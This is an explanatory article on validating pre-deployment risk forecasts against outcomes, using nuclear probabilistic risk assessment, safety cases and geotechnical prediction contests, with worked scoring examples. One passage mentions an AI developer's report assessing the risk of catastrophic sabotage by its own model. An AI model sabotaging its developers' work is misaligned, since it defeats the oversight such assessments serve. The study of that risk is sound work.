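# Checking Pre-Deployment Risk Forecasts Against What Happened, in Engineering and in AI Safety Cases

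## What a risk forecast is and what checking it means

A risk forecast is a prediction, made before a system goes into use, of how it will behave or how often it will cause a given harm. Engineers write such forecasts for dams, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models. Owners and regulators rely on them to decide whether to build, license or keep running a system. Once the system is in use, people can compare the forecast with measurements and accidents, which is called ex-post validation. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that several industries apply numerical risk analysis widely in design, licensing and operation, but that academic research on its validity is much scarcer.

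Forecasts made before deployment fall into three kinds:

- A measurable quantity: "this embankment will settle 100 millimetres in two years."
- The frequency of a rare event: "an accident will damage this reactor's core once in 100,000 reactor-years" (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).
- A claim that something will not happen or cannot be done: "no single pump failure can leave the core without cooling."

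The kind of forecast largely determines how much a later check can show. Surveying any finished embankment gives the forecast's error in millimetres. A single reactor gives almost no information about a core damage frequency. As Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, forty years without an accident at one plant are negligible evidence for a forecast of one accident in a million years. Claims that something cannot happen are easier to refute than to confirm. One occurrence refutes the claim about the pump, but a long period without one may mean only that no pump ever failed.

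### Who writes the forecasts, and for whom

Most of these forecasts appear in two kinds of document. The first is a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which calculates how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. Nuclear engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, explains the procedure in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. The analyst chooses an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in the core, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe. An event tree then branches according to whether each protective system works and what the operators do. For each system, a fault tree shows which combinations of component failures would disable it. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures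 that follow gives the frequency of one accident sequence. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence adds one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the core damage frequency. Analysts can also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and then what it would do to people and land, but the uncertainty grows at each stage.

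The result is a range of values with probabilities attached. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, gives an example in which the analyst sees a 5 percent chance that the core damage frequency is below one in a million per reactor-year and a 5 percent chance that it is above one in 10,000. The median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. NRC guidance compares the mean with its acceptance guidelines. Anyone who checks the forecast years later has to know whether it was the median or the mean, since the two differ almost threefold.

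Plant owners commission or write PRAs of their own plants, and the NRC keeps separate models covering all operating commercial reactors in the United States. Owners use the results to plan maintenance and to support requests for changes to their licences. The NRC uses them to judge those requests, to decide what sort of inspection team to send after an incident, and to justify new rules. PRA findings prompted the NRC's 1988 rule requiring plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a specified time. By policy, the NRC also weighs safety margins, layers of backup protection and compliance with existing regulations, rather than deciding a matter on a PRA alone.

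The other document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition is close to the British defence standard's, as quoted in the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), and to the one in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles (BSI, *safety case*, 2023). A QRA often supplies some of the evidence. The writer adds claims about design, staffing and procedures, and many of these claims take the form "this cannot happen" or "this barrier will hold."

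The organisation that runs the hazardous activity normally writes the safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls that organisation the dutyholder and treats it as both the owner and the main user of the case, while ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is adequate. Under ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, the dutyholder should also identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness in its own argument. In defence projects, the team responsible for the equipment assembles the case from its own and its contractors' material, and reports on it before user trials, production and entry into service. According to ASEMS, later reports present the rate at which safety-relevant events occur in operation, which is the data needed for a comparison with the forecast.

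Whether anyone compares the forecast with what happened depends partly on whether the safety case stays in use after approval. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance meant to make safety cases working documents again, as originally intended, rather than paperwork written mainly to satisfy the regulator. The term "safety case" is also used in AI, with some caution. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low, but it called its document a "risk report". Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) explains that Anthropic chose this name because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached.

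### Checking before use and checking afterwards

Before a system enters service, engineers can check the model behind a forecast by comparing its output with laboratory tests or another model's output, or by asking outside experts to look for errors. These checks catch bad arithmetic and missing failure modes, but they cannot show what the finished system will do under conditions nobody thought to test. Rae and colleagues observe that for rare accidents, analysts have to rely on "process claims", meaning that they trust the forecast because competent people followed a sound procedure.

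Checking a risk forecast means comparing it with what the system did. The forecaster must have fixed the forecast before anyone knew the outcome, a condition that the geotechnical engineer T. William Lambe built into his Class A, B and C labels for predictions. The outcome data must also be new to the forecaster. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies found the component failure rates in earlier PRAs generally consistent with operating records, but they add that this is unsurprising because analysts derive those rates from operating experience. Their comparison for initiating events carries more weight, because early analysts relied on expert judgment to estimate how often those events would occur. The experts' estimates were too pessimistic, exceeding later statistical estimates. Even so, an accurate failure rate for pumps does not confirm a core damage frequency, since the analyst may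 have left out an important accident sequence.

The NRC staff would object to the word "forecast". Siu and colleagues say flatly that PRAs do not predict the future, and compare a PRA to a gambler's knowledge of two fair dice. Seven is the most likely total, with a probability of 6 in 36, but knowing this does not tell the gambler what the next roll will be. Likewise, an accident along a path that the PRA rated very unlikely does not prove the PRA wrong. They are right about a single roll, but over 3,600 rolls the gambler should see about 600 sevens, and 900 would be strong evidence that the dice are not fair. A stated frequency is a claim about the long run, so later experience can count for or against it, although reactors provide few trials.

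### Bias, scatter, calibration and exposure

Suppose an engineer forecasts that each of five embankments will settle 100 millimetres, and surveyors later measure 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 millimetres. Geotechnical engineers call the measured value divided by the predicted value the model factor. Here it ranges from 1.0 to 1.4 and averages 1.2. The bias of a set of forecasts is their average tendency to lie above or below the outcomes. These embankments settled 20 percent more than forecast on average, so if settlement does damage, the forecasts were optimistic. Scatter is how widely the individual errors spread around their average. One common measure of it is the standard deviation of the model factors, which is about 0.16 here.

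A colleague with factors of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 would have no bias but twice the scatter. The first engineer's forecasts are easier to correct, because multiplying the next one by 1.2 removes most of the error if the next site resembles the last five. The colleague can only allow a wider margin or find a better method.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities or rates and the frequencies observed later. Suppose the first engineer also gave each of the five embankments a 10 percent chance of settling more than 125 millimetres, and two of them, or 40 percent, did. With only five cases, this is weak evidence of poor calibration. If the embankments behave independently, a perfectly calibrated engineer would see two or more such results about 8 percent of the time.

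Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts events, in units such as reactor-years, flights, miles or conversations. A count of failures means little without it. Siu and colleagues use the example of a nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. Over five years at one plant, the expected number of losses is 0.25, so a record with no losses would barely test the forecast. A hundred such plants over the same five years provide 500 plant-years and an expected 25 losses, and a count of 5 or 60 would be hard to reconcile with the forecast. Combining plants in this way assumes that they are alike in design and operation. The NRC staff accept this assumption as roughly true for individual components but reject it for whole plants.

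### An accurate number or a useful exercise

A bad result discredits different claims depending on what the risk assessment was for. Rae and colleagues looked at the purposes people gave for real risk assessments, such as comparing a risk with a target, choosing between designs and improving a design, and asked what each purpose assumes. Some purposes require the accuracy claim, that the estimate of total risk is close enough to the truth for people to make correct decisions with it. If the limit for an aircraft system is one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8, an error of more than 0.2 could let an unsafe system through. Other purposes need only a usefulness claim, that carrying out the assessment makes the system safer even if the total is wrong. A stronger version of the usefulness claim is that the numerical work improves safety measurably more than similar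 work without numbers.

Rae and colleagues call the accuracy claim false and the stronger usefulness claim plausible but untested. They readily believe that QRA does some good, but think this is too little to justify such an expensive practice. The case against accuracy hardly uses accident records. It comes mainly from benchmark exercises, in which separate teams assessed the same plant and reached widely different answers. This is fair evidence, since answers that far apart cannot all be near the truth. Some industries may still do better than others, and in 2014 Rae and colleagues knew of no research on the properties that assessments within one sector share.

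Comparing a forecast with later outcomes directly tests its accuracy, at least where exposure is large enough, but hardly tests its usefulness. WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 reactor study and the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, found that small pipe breaks could matter more to risk than the large break that designers had treated as the worst case. That finding was useful even if the study's total was off by a factor of ten. Measuring the usefulness of a QRA would require comparable projects with and without one. Practitioners say they gain from putting numbers on risk, but Rae and colleagues note that they have no such comparison. A useful assessment can also spoil the test of its accuracy. If the owner reads it and replaces a weak valve that it identified, the later accident record comes from a safer plant than the one the analyst described.

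The meaning of "valid" is also disputed. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, argue that it depends on the aim of the analysis. An assessment can be valid in the sense that its numbers are close to the underlying true risk, or in the sense that its probabilities adequately express the assessor's uncertainty about what is unknown. (Rosqvist (2010), in the commentary *On the validation of risk analysis*, says the paper has four criteria.) The first sense presupposes that a true rate exists. The second suits the Bayesian view, on which a probability is a degree of belief and there is no "true" probability for a forecaster to miss. On this view, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, a probability of 0.1 means that the assessor is as unsure of the event as of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. PRAs mix the two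 approaches, since the core damage frequency is a rate in the world and the percentiles around it describe the analyst's state of knowledge.

Outcomes are evidence of how close a forecast probability is to the true rate. If someone assigns a 10 percent probability to hundreds of different events, about a tenth of them should occur, whatever that person believes probability to be. Anyone who acts on the forecasts has reason to want that check. Outcomes cannot show whether an assessor reported their doubts honestly, and an honest assessor may still be badly informed.

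Checking a forecast involves five tasks. First, someone records the forecast before the outcome occurs, with its date, its conditions and the exact quantity it refers to. Second, where there are measurements, someone scores the forecast against them for bias, scatter and calibration. Third, rare events need their own tests, which take account of exposure and use precursors, or near-accidents. Fourth, when a forecast misses, investigators trace the error to its cause, which may be a wrong input, a missing failure mode or a system that people used differently from the plan. Fifth, the forecaster corrects the next forecast by an amount that depends on that cause. For example, the factor of 1.2 from the five embankments may not help at all on a different soil.

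## Recording a forecast so that it can be checked

An engineer who already knows how far an embankment settled can adjust a calculation until it agrees, and may not notice doing so. People also tend to remember giving higher probabilities than they did to events that then happened. The remedy is to write down and date the forecast before the forecaster can see any results. Researchers in medicine and psychology call this preregistration. Before they look at the data, they file their hypothesis and their planned measurements and analysis, often in a public registry. They include the analysis because otherwise they could try several and report the most flattering one.

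Engineers can do the same less formally. Poulos (2004), in *Success and Failure in Predicting Pile Performance*, describes load tests on trial piles (concrete columns cast in the ground to carry a building) for the Emirates Towers in Dubai. The project's main consultant had Poulos's predictions before testing began. OpenAI likewise finalized its forecasts for the model GPT-5.4 before looking at usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. If a forecast is confidential, the forecaster can deposit it with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited the text. The register has to list every forecast, because otherwise a firm could file twenty and later mention only the most accurate.

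### Before, during and after the event

In 1973 Lambe classified predictions by when the predictor made them and whether the results were known by then. The geotechnical engineer Morgenstern reproduces the scheme in a lecture:

| Class | When the predictor makes it | Results at that time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the event | None exist yet |
| B | During the event | Known or unknown |
| C | After the event | Known or unknown |

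For an embankment, the event covers the filling and the months or years of settlement that follow. A calculation made during design is Class A. One made halfway through filling is Class B, whether or not the engineer has seen the first readings. Engineers usually call a Class C calculation a back-analysis if it was made with knowledge of the readings.

Later writers use the labels more loosely. Poulos counts a prediction as Class A if the predictor made it before the measurements were known, whatever the date. For example, builders finished the Ballina test embankment, on soft clay in New South Wales, in 2013, and engineers presented their predictions at a symposium in 2016, according to *Numerical prediction of the Ballina test embankment using an advanced constitutive model* (Barron, Rouainia and Charlton, 2022). Entrants called their predictions Class A because they had no field data,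 but under Lambe's date-based system they were apparently Class B or C with results unknown. This difference hardly matters for checking a forecast, provided the organisers withheld the readings from the entrants. But a class letter alone is too little information, so the record should give the date and state which measurements the forecaster had seen.

### The six steps of a prediction

Lambe also divided the making of a prediction into six steps, which Poulos restates and applies to the Dubai piles:

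1. Determine the field situation. Drillers sank 23 boreholes at the site, the deepest to about 80 metres.
2. Simplify it. Poulos represented the ground under the whole site as seven layers.
3. Determine the mechanisms of behaviour. A single pile passes its load to the ground through friction along its sides and pressure at its base.
4. Select a method of analysis and the parameters it needs, such as the stiffness of each layer.
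5. Manipulate the method and parameters to obtain the prediction, which today mostly means running a computer program.
6. Portray the prediction, for instance as a curve of settlement against load.

Poulos extends Lambe's steps with those that make a check possible: measuring the performance, interpreting the measurements, comparing them with the prediction, working out why the prediction succeeded or failed, and improving the process. A mistake can enter at any of Lambe's steps, so the forecaster should keep what each one produced. If the file holds only the final curve, a later reader cannot tell whether the boreholes missed a layer or the engineer chose the wrong stiffness.

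### Why a good fit afterwards proves little

Several teams published both a Class A prediction and a Class C back-analysis of the Ballina embankment. The Class A prediction in *Numerical prediction and back-calculation of time-dependent behaviour of Ballina test embankment* (Jostad, Palmieri and colleagues, 2017) was about 20 percent below the settlement measured three years after construction. The team then obtained an excellent match with the same program and soil model by changing the input parameters in ways they considered reasonable.

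A simple calculation shows why the second result is weak evidence. The settlement of a clay layer is roughly its thickness times the added load, divided by the stiffness of the clay. Suppose an engineer assumes 10 metres of clay, a load of 60 kilopascals and a stiffness of 3,000 kilopascals. The forecast is 200 millimetres, and surveyors measure 250. Lowering the stiffness to 2,400 kilopascals gives 250, but so does keeping the original stiffness and assuming that the boreholes missed 2.5 metres of clay. At the next site, where boreholes show 5 metres of clay under the same load, the first correction gives 125 millimetres. The second gives 150 if the boreholes again miss 2.5 metres. Because both corrections fit the old data, only a new forecast, fixed in advance, can distinguish between them.

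Errors can also cancel. If the true load and stiffness are 60 and 3,000 kilopascals, an engineer who sets both a fifth too low still forecasts the correct 200 millimetres. Errors probably cancelled in part in the Class A prediction by Jostad and colleagues. They traced the shortfall mainly to a layer they had modelled as too stiff and a soil model that underestimated how far the clay would shear. But they had also overestimated how easily water flows sideways through the clay, which should have raised the predicted settlement, because clay settles as water leaves it.

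Poulos's refit of the Emirates Towers illustrates how much room an analyst has to choose assumptions once the outcome is known. He had predicted a maximum settlement of 138 millimetres for the hotel tower, but after 10 to 12 months of construction, both towers had settled only about a quarter as much as predicted for that stage. He then tried four other sets of assumptions about the stiffness of the ground, all of which he considers credible, and obtained maxima of 122, 74, 58 and 40 millimetres. The set that gives 40 implies about 12 millimetres at one monitoring point during construction, where the instruments had shown about 10. He has good physical reasons for assuming stiffer ground at depth, but he looked for them after seeing that his prediction was too high. If the tower had settled 74 millimetres, he could have chosen a different set.

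In a paper published years after the readings, Barron and colleagues calculated a settlement of 1.518 metres at Ballina, where the measured value was 1.52. They took their clay parameters from laboratory and site tests rather than from the settlement record, which counts in their favour, but they still had to choose values for the drains and the disturbed soil around them. Although the calculated settlement was close to the measured one, their model overestimated the peak water pressure near the surface. Hernvall (2021), in *Changes in undrained shear strength as a function of time under embankments*, warns that even "correct" settlement predictions do not imply a correct model of the system.

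Back-analysis is still useful for finding explanations, though it is a poor way to confirm them. Indraratna, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *Class A and C predictions for Ballina trial embankment with vertical drains*, added creep, the slow deformation of clay under constant load, between their two rounds of predictions. The second round was more accurate, especially after the first 1 to 1.5 years. Lim, Pineda and colleagues (2018), in *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay*, also improved their predictions, by working out what stresses the clay had undergone and using them to choose better soil parameters. Both are specific proposals that someone can test on the next embankment. Analysts who know the answer also don't always match it. Poulos calculated 440 millimetres for a block of grain silos whose published maximum was 185.

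### What the record must contain

A forecast that someone else can check years later needs at least eight entries.

- The quantity and its unit. EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a training page for weather forecasters, requires a clear definition of the event and the same definition for forecast and observation. "Settlement" might mean the largest value, the average or the difference between two corners.
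- The measuring procedure, including the date of the first reading and any corrections. At Ballina the water-pressure gauges sank with the clay, and Barron and colleagues had to allow for this before comparing anything.
- The population and time window. A failure rate for "our pumps" needs a list of the pumps and the years it covers.
- The uncertainty range, with its probability. "Between 140 and 286 millimetres" means little until the forecaster adds "with 80 percent probability".
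- The assumptions. Rae and colleagues give the example of an analyst who reports a risk of one in 100 million per year "if the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct". The audience may hear only the number.
- The mitigations that the forecaster expects to work.
- The version of the system, down to the drawing revision or software release.
- The result that would count as a miss.

Of the things to record, the mitigations need the most thought. A blocked drainage system flooded the Ballina site after 200 days. If the forecast covered only an embankment with working drainage, this failure puts the case outside the forecast's scope. If it covered the total risk to the owner, the failure should count as part of the outcome. Forecasters have to choose the scope beforehand, because afterwards they will be tempted to blame every miss on a failed mitigation.

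A forecast should also describe the same system that will be measured. At Haarajoki in Finland, engineers built half of a test embankment on natural clay and half on clay with vertical drains. Hernvall notes that the drained half affected the undrained half, so the undrained half probably settled slightly more than it would have if the whole embankment had been undrained. Its measured settlement would therefore be a slightly unfair test of a forecast for a wholly undrained embankment.

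Without an agreed definition of a miss, people judge a forecast's accuracy in vague terms. Poulos estimated that one Dubai test pile could carry about 23 meganewtons, and in the test it carried 30. He describes the pile predictions as in good agreement with the measurements. Morgenstern's lecture gives a scale that an engineer could adopt in advance. A prediction within 5 percent of the actual value is excellent, within 15 percent good, within 25 percent fair, within 50 percent poor, and beyond that bad. On that scale, predicting 23 when the pile could carry at least 30 is fair at best. The record must also state whether the error is a percentage of the forecast or of the measurement. If the forecast is 200 millimetres and the measurement is 155, the forecast is about 29 percent above the measurement, which is poor, but the measurement is only 22.5 percent below the forecast, which would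 look fair.

### Assessments that nobody can check

Rae and colleagues sort the flaws of quantitative risk assessments into levels of maturity, and an assessment must be free of all the flaws at one level before it can reach the next. At the lowest level, which they call "unrepeatable", the documents are too incomplete for a reader to reconstruct what the analysts did, so the reader cannot judge it either.

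Some of these assessments do not identify their source material, or cite a system description without a version number. After finding errors in an assessment, Rae and colleagues have learned that the issue was "already fixed in the design", which left them with little confidence in the rest. Other assessments omit the purpose, the system boundary, the scope or the criteria for judging the result. Some omit the method or leave it ambiguous, for example by doing the calculations in undocumented spreadsheet macros. Others give conclusions that are vague or incomplete, or that lack the numbers needed for the decision. Sometimes the conclusions appear only in a slide presentation that accompanies the report, which Charles Haddon-Cave criticised in his review of the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230.

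The ranking is Rae and colleagues' judgment, and they call the model a hypothesis, but they have good reason to put documentation first. Nobody can safely use a badly documented assessment, whereas a competent engineer can make some safe use of a flawed one if its flaws are visible. Fixing the lowest-level flaws is not enough for a later comparison with outcomes, though, because an assessment can have a clear scope, method and result and still make no arrangement for anyone to track its assumptions or confirm its estimates in use. Rae and colleagues list those omissions two levels higher, as shortfalls in the recommendations. Anyone who wants to validate a forecast needs both the clear documentation and the arrangements for follow-up from the start, because nobody can measure pre-construction conditions after construction has begun.

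### From "low risk" to a forecast with numbers

Consider a sentence that could stand in many design reports: "The risk of excessive settlement is low." No measurement could contradict it, since the author can decide later what "excessive" and "low" meant. Suppose the sentence concerns a road embankment on soft clay, and the road's owner explains that drainage pipes under it will crack if the ground settles more than 300 millimetres. The engineer could then file this invented but realistic record, dated before the first load of fill:

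| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest settlement of the original ground surface at any of five plates under the centreline, in millimetres |
| Measurement | Monthly survey against a benchmark on rock; first reading before filling |
| Population and window | This 200-metre embankment; 18 months from the start of filling |
| Uncertainty | Median 200; 80 percent range 140 to 286; 7 percent chance of more than 300 |
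| Assumptions | Clay 8 to 10 metres thick; finished embankment 3 metres high |
| Mitigations | Vertical drains every 1.2 metres; if they clog, the result still counts |
| Version | Design drawings, revision C |
| Miss | Any result outside 140 to 286 |

The uncertainty figures assume that the logarithm of the settlement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.28, which the engineer might estimate from errors on earlier jobs. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, from about 140 millimetres (200 × e^(−0.36)) to about 286 millimetres (200 × e^(0.36)). The 300-millimetre limit is ln(1.5)/0.28, or 1.45, standard deviations above the median, so the probability of exceeding it is about 7 percent. Stating this figure instead of "low" lets the owner decide whether the risk is acceptable.

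A perfectly calibrated engineer would miss an 80% range one time in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Over twenty comparable and independent embankments, four misses would be normal, but ten would be strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

Frequencies and claims of impossibility need the same entries, with a different emphasis. For a frequency, the forecaster must also specify the unit of exposure. For a claim of impossibility, such as that no single pump failure can leave a reactor core without cooling, the owner should commit in the record to logging every pump failure, so that a later reader can count how often the claim was tested.

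### One number, a range or a distribution

*David B. Stephenson's proposed classification scheme for forecasts* separates deterministic forecasts, which give a single value, from probabilistic ones, which give a probability for every possible value. A single value is easy to score, but it doesn't show how confident the forecaster was, and it may be unclear whether it is a best estimate or a cautious one. Poulos suggests that his calculated tower settlements were too high partly because he had made them for design, where engineers prefer to err on the safe side, whereas he had made the pile calculations as predictions. A reader who mistakes a cautious design value for a best estimate will find a bias that was intentional. The forecaster should record whether the number is a mean, a median or a deliberately cautious value.

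A range adds information about confidence, but a forecaster can make it so wide that the outcome always falls inside it. It also doesn't show how bad things might get beyond its upper end. A full distribution covers every outcome, but few engineers know the far tail well enough to draw it. *Resolving major discrepancies between predicted and monitored settlements of a highway embankment* reports settlement that exceeded predictions by nearly 300 percent in some areas and was less than 20 percent of the predicted amount in others. In the worked example, nearly four times the median would be almost 800 millimetres. The assumed distribution gives that less than one chance in a million, which is hard to believe given the highway results. A median, an 80 percent range and a probability of crossing the limit that matters are usually a fair compromise. They support most scoring methods and don't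 require the forecaster to estimate the extremes.

### Changing a forecast before the results arrive

Projects can change after a forecaster records a prediction. In Dubai, the engineers learned more about the ground while installing the test piles, and Poulos adjusted his model slightly before the tests. This was legitimate because he had new information about the ground but no test results. One test pile was also 700 millimetres in diameter instead of the planned 600. Friction along the sides grows with the diameter, so this alone should increase the pull the pile can resist by about a sixth. Poulos left the pull-out prediction at the old diameter and explained the difference, but he modified the prediction for the sideways-load test. He does not state whether he did so before or after seeing that test's results, which a reader needs to know to judge how well the prediction matched them.

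The safest rule is never to overwrite a forecast. The forecaster instead adds a dated amendment that gives the reason for the change and lists any measurements already seen. Someone then scores both versions. Scoring the original tests the whole process, including the guess about what the builders would build, while scoring the amended version tests the method with the right inputs. The same rule applies to the definition of a miss, which people may be more eager to change than the forecast.

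A forecast revised after early readings should be scored only on what was still unknown when it was revised. Suppose the road embankment has settled 120 millimetres after six months, the engineer revises the 18-month forecast to 210, and the final figure is 250. The revised forecast was 40 millimetres too low, which gives a model factor of 1.19 (250/210) if it is scored on total settlement. But the engineer had already measured the first 120 millimetres, so the revision forecast only another 90. The ground settled another 130, so the model factor is 1.44 (130/90).

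## Scoring forecasts of measurable quantities

Geotechnical engineers have often tested their forecasts at full scale. They build an embankment, a footing or a pile, ask experts to predict how it will behave, and then load it, sometimes until it fails. They compare the result, in millimetres or kilonewtons, with the predictions, usually by calculating the model factor (the measured value divided by the predicted value). Phoon and Tang (2019), in *Characterisation of geotechnical model uncertainty*, attribute the difference between the two values to the simplifications in any model and to the effects of real construction. They consider the probability distribution of the model factor arguably the simplest complete description of a model's uncertainty. Engineers usually summarise this distribution by its mean, which measures bias, and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided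 by the mean), which measures scatter.

### A worked example with five settlements

Suppose an engineer has predicted the settlement of five embankments of different sizes, and surveyors have now measured them all.

| Embankment | Predicted (mm) | Measured (mm) | Model factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |

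The factors add up to 5.5, so their mean is 1.10. On average, the ground settled 10 percent more than predicted. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.48. Dividing this by four (one less than the number of cases) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.35. Dividing the unrounded standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.31.

Five embankments are too few to justify multiplying the next forecast by 1.10. The standard error of the mean is 0.35 divided by the square root of five, or about 0.15, so the results are compatible with an engineer who has no bias. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 48 embankments with the same scatter.

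The method of averaging also matters. The five embankments settled 890 millimetres in total against a predicted 900, which suggests almost no bias, but the largest embankment dominates those totals. Dividing predicted by measured settlement, instead of measured by predicted, gives a mean of 0.98, so the predictions look 2 percent low rather than about 10 percent. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five factors, avoids that inconsistency. It is 1.06 here, and inverting every ratio gives 1/1.06. Published biases are therefore comparable only if they use the same ratio (measured to predicted, or the reverse) and the same kind of average.

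### When a high factor is good news

A forecast is optimistic when the model factor is above 1 for a harmful quantity such as settlement, or below 1 for a protective one such as load capacity. A factor of 1.3 for settlement means that the ground sank 30 percent more than the engineer expected, and pipes or pavements may crack. The same factor for load capacity means that the foundation can carry 30 percent more than expected, so the building is safer than the forecast implied, though the owner may have paid for too much concrete.

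In the Dubai pile tests, Poulos predicted a pull-out capacity of about 4.7 meganewtons for one pile, and the test reached 5.5. The model factor, measured capacity divided by predicted capacity, is therefore at least 1.17. Averaging it with a factor for settlement would be meaningless, because a factor above 1 is on the safe side for capacity but on the unsafe side for settlement. Any table of model factors therefore has to state which quantity each factor refers to.

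### Morgenstern's grades and four contests

The table below converts Morgenstern's grades into model factors. Each row also covers the better grades above it. The last column applies the scale to a trial embankment at Muar in Malaysia, which failed when it stood 4.7 metres above the surrounding ground.

| Grade | Prediction as a percentage of the actual value | Model factor | Predicted height at Muar (m) |
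|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 95 to 105 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 4.47 to 4.94 |
| Good or better | 85 to 115 | 0.87 to 1.18 | 4.00 to 5.41 |
| Fair or better | 75 to 125 | 0.80 to 1.33 | 3.53 to 5.88 |
| Poor or better | 50 to 150 | 0.67 to 2.00 | 2.35 to 7.05 |
| Bad | below 50 or above 150 | below 0.67 or above 2.00 | below 2.35 or above 7.05 |

Morgenstern's slide gives the upper limit for "bad" as 105 percent, but this must be a misprint for 150, since the "poor" grade runs up to 150. The scale is also lopsided in ratio terms. A prediction of half the actual value is just within "poor", while a prediction of twice the actual value is well into "bad". Grading high predictions more harshly makes sense for capacity, where they are the dangerous ones, but not for settlement, where low predictions are more dangerous.

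Morgenstern applied the grades to four contests: an embankment at MIT with 10 predictors, the Muar embankment with 31, footings on sand with 30 or 31 depending on the quantity predicted, and a driven pile with 16.

The Malaysian Highway Authority built the Muar embankment in 1989 to help it design a highway on soft marine clay. El-Ramly, Morgenstern and Cruden, in *Probabilistic Stability Analysis of an Embankment on Soft Clay*, report that thirty consultants received the same site data before construction and predicted, among other things, the height at which the embankment would fail. It failed after builders had placed 5.4 metres of fill. The ground had sunk by about 0.7 metres under the load, so the embankment stood only 4.7 metres above the original ground level. A consultant who confused the thickness of the fill with the height above ground would have been 15 percent out even if the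 rest of the calculation was perfect. The organisers withheld the field data until a symposium in Kuala Lumpur that November, according to Indraratna, Balasubramaniam and Balachandran, who also made their predictions before the failure.

The predicted heights varied widely, and El-Ramly and colleagues take this as evidence that the profession still forecasts slope failures poorly. Their later analysis suggests that some of the variation was unavoidable. They calculated the factor of safety, which is the ground's resistance to shearing divided by the load acting to shear it. A value below 1 means failure. For the height at which the embankment failed, they obtained a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives only a 24 percent probability of failure. Much of that uncertainty came from the strength of the fill and from an empirical correction that engineers apply to strengths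 measured with a vane, a small bladed tool twisted in the clay. A careful consultant using average values for both would have predicted that the embankment could be built higher than it was.

*Large Scale Load Tests and Data Base of Spread Footings on Sand* (Briaud and Gibbens, 1997) reports the load tests for the contest on sand, which used five square footings 1 to 3 metres wide. Entrants had all the site test results and predicted the loads that would push each footing down by 25 and 150 millimetres. Few predictions came close to the measurements. Morgenstern graded capacity and settlement separately for these footings, and shaft friction and base resistance separately for the driven pile. Scoring the parts separately exposes errors that would cancel in the total.

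### Fifty predictions for one footing

The best-documented contest was held on soft clay at Ballina. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) lists every entry. The researchers cast two almost identical concrete footings, 1.8 metres square, in pits 1.5 metres deep. About a month later they stacked concrete blocks on each one until it failed, which took about an hour. The capacity was 205 kilonewtons, and the settlement was 3 millimetres at a quarter of that load and 6 millimetres at half.

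Eighty-eight engineers from 13 countries submitted 50 predictions. The predicted capacities ranged from 130 to 2,239 kilonewtons, and 41 of the 50 were too high. The mean model factor was 0.69 and the coefficient of variation was 0.49, so the typical prediction was strongly optimistic and the predictions varied widely. On Morgenstern's scale, one prediction was excellent, three good, four fair, 14 poor and 28 bad.

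The method of calculation explains little of this. Many entrants used a standard formula,

capacity = A × (Nc × su + q × Nq),

where A is the footing's area, su is the strength of the clay, q is the pressure of any soil beside the footing, and Nc and Nq are standard factors. The most accurate entrant took Nc as 6 and su as 10 kilopascals. The entrant also set Nq to zero, because a gap separated the footing from the wall of the pit, so no soil pressed down beside it. The formula then gives 3.24 × 60 = 194 kilonewtons, which the entrant rounded up to 200. The least accurate entrant, at 2,239, used the same formula.

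Doherty and colleagues checked whether the site data could explain the errors and found that they did so only partly. They put the strengths from six kinds of soil test into one simple computer model, which gave capacities between 152 and 274 kilonewtons, four of them within about 7 percent of the measured value. They already knew that value, but they used straightforward fits to the data. Overlooking the gap around the footing could raise a forecast by up to about 50 percent. Combining that mistake with the highest strength would give only about 410 kilonewtons, and 17 entries were above that.

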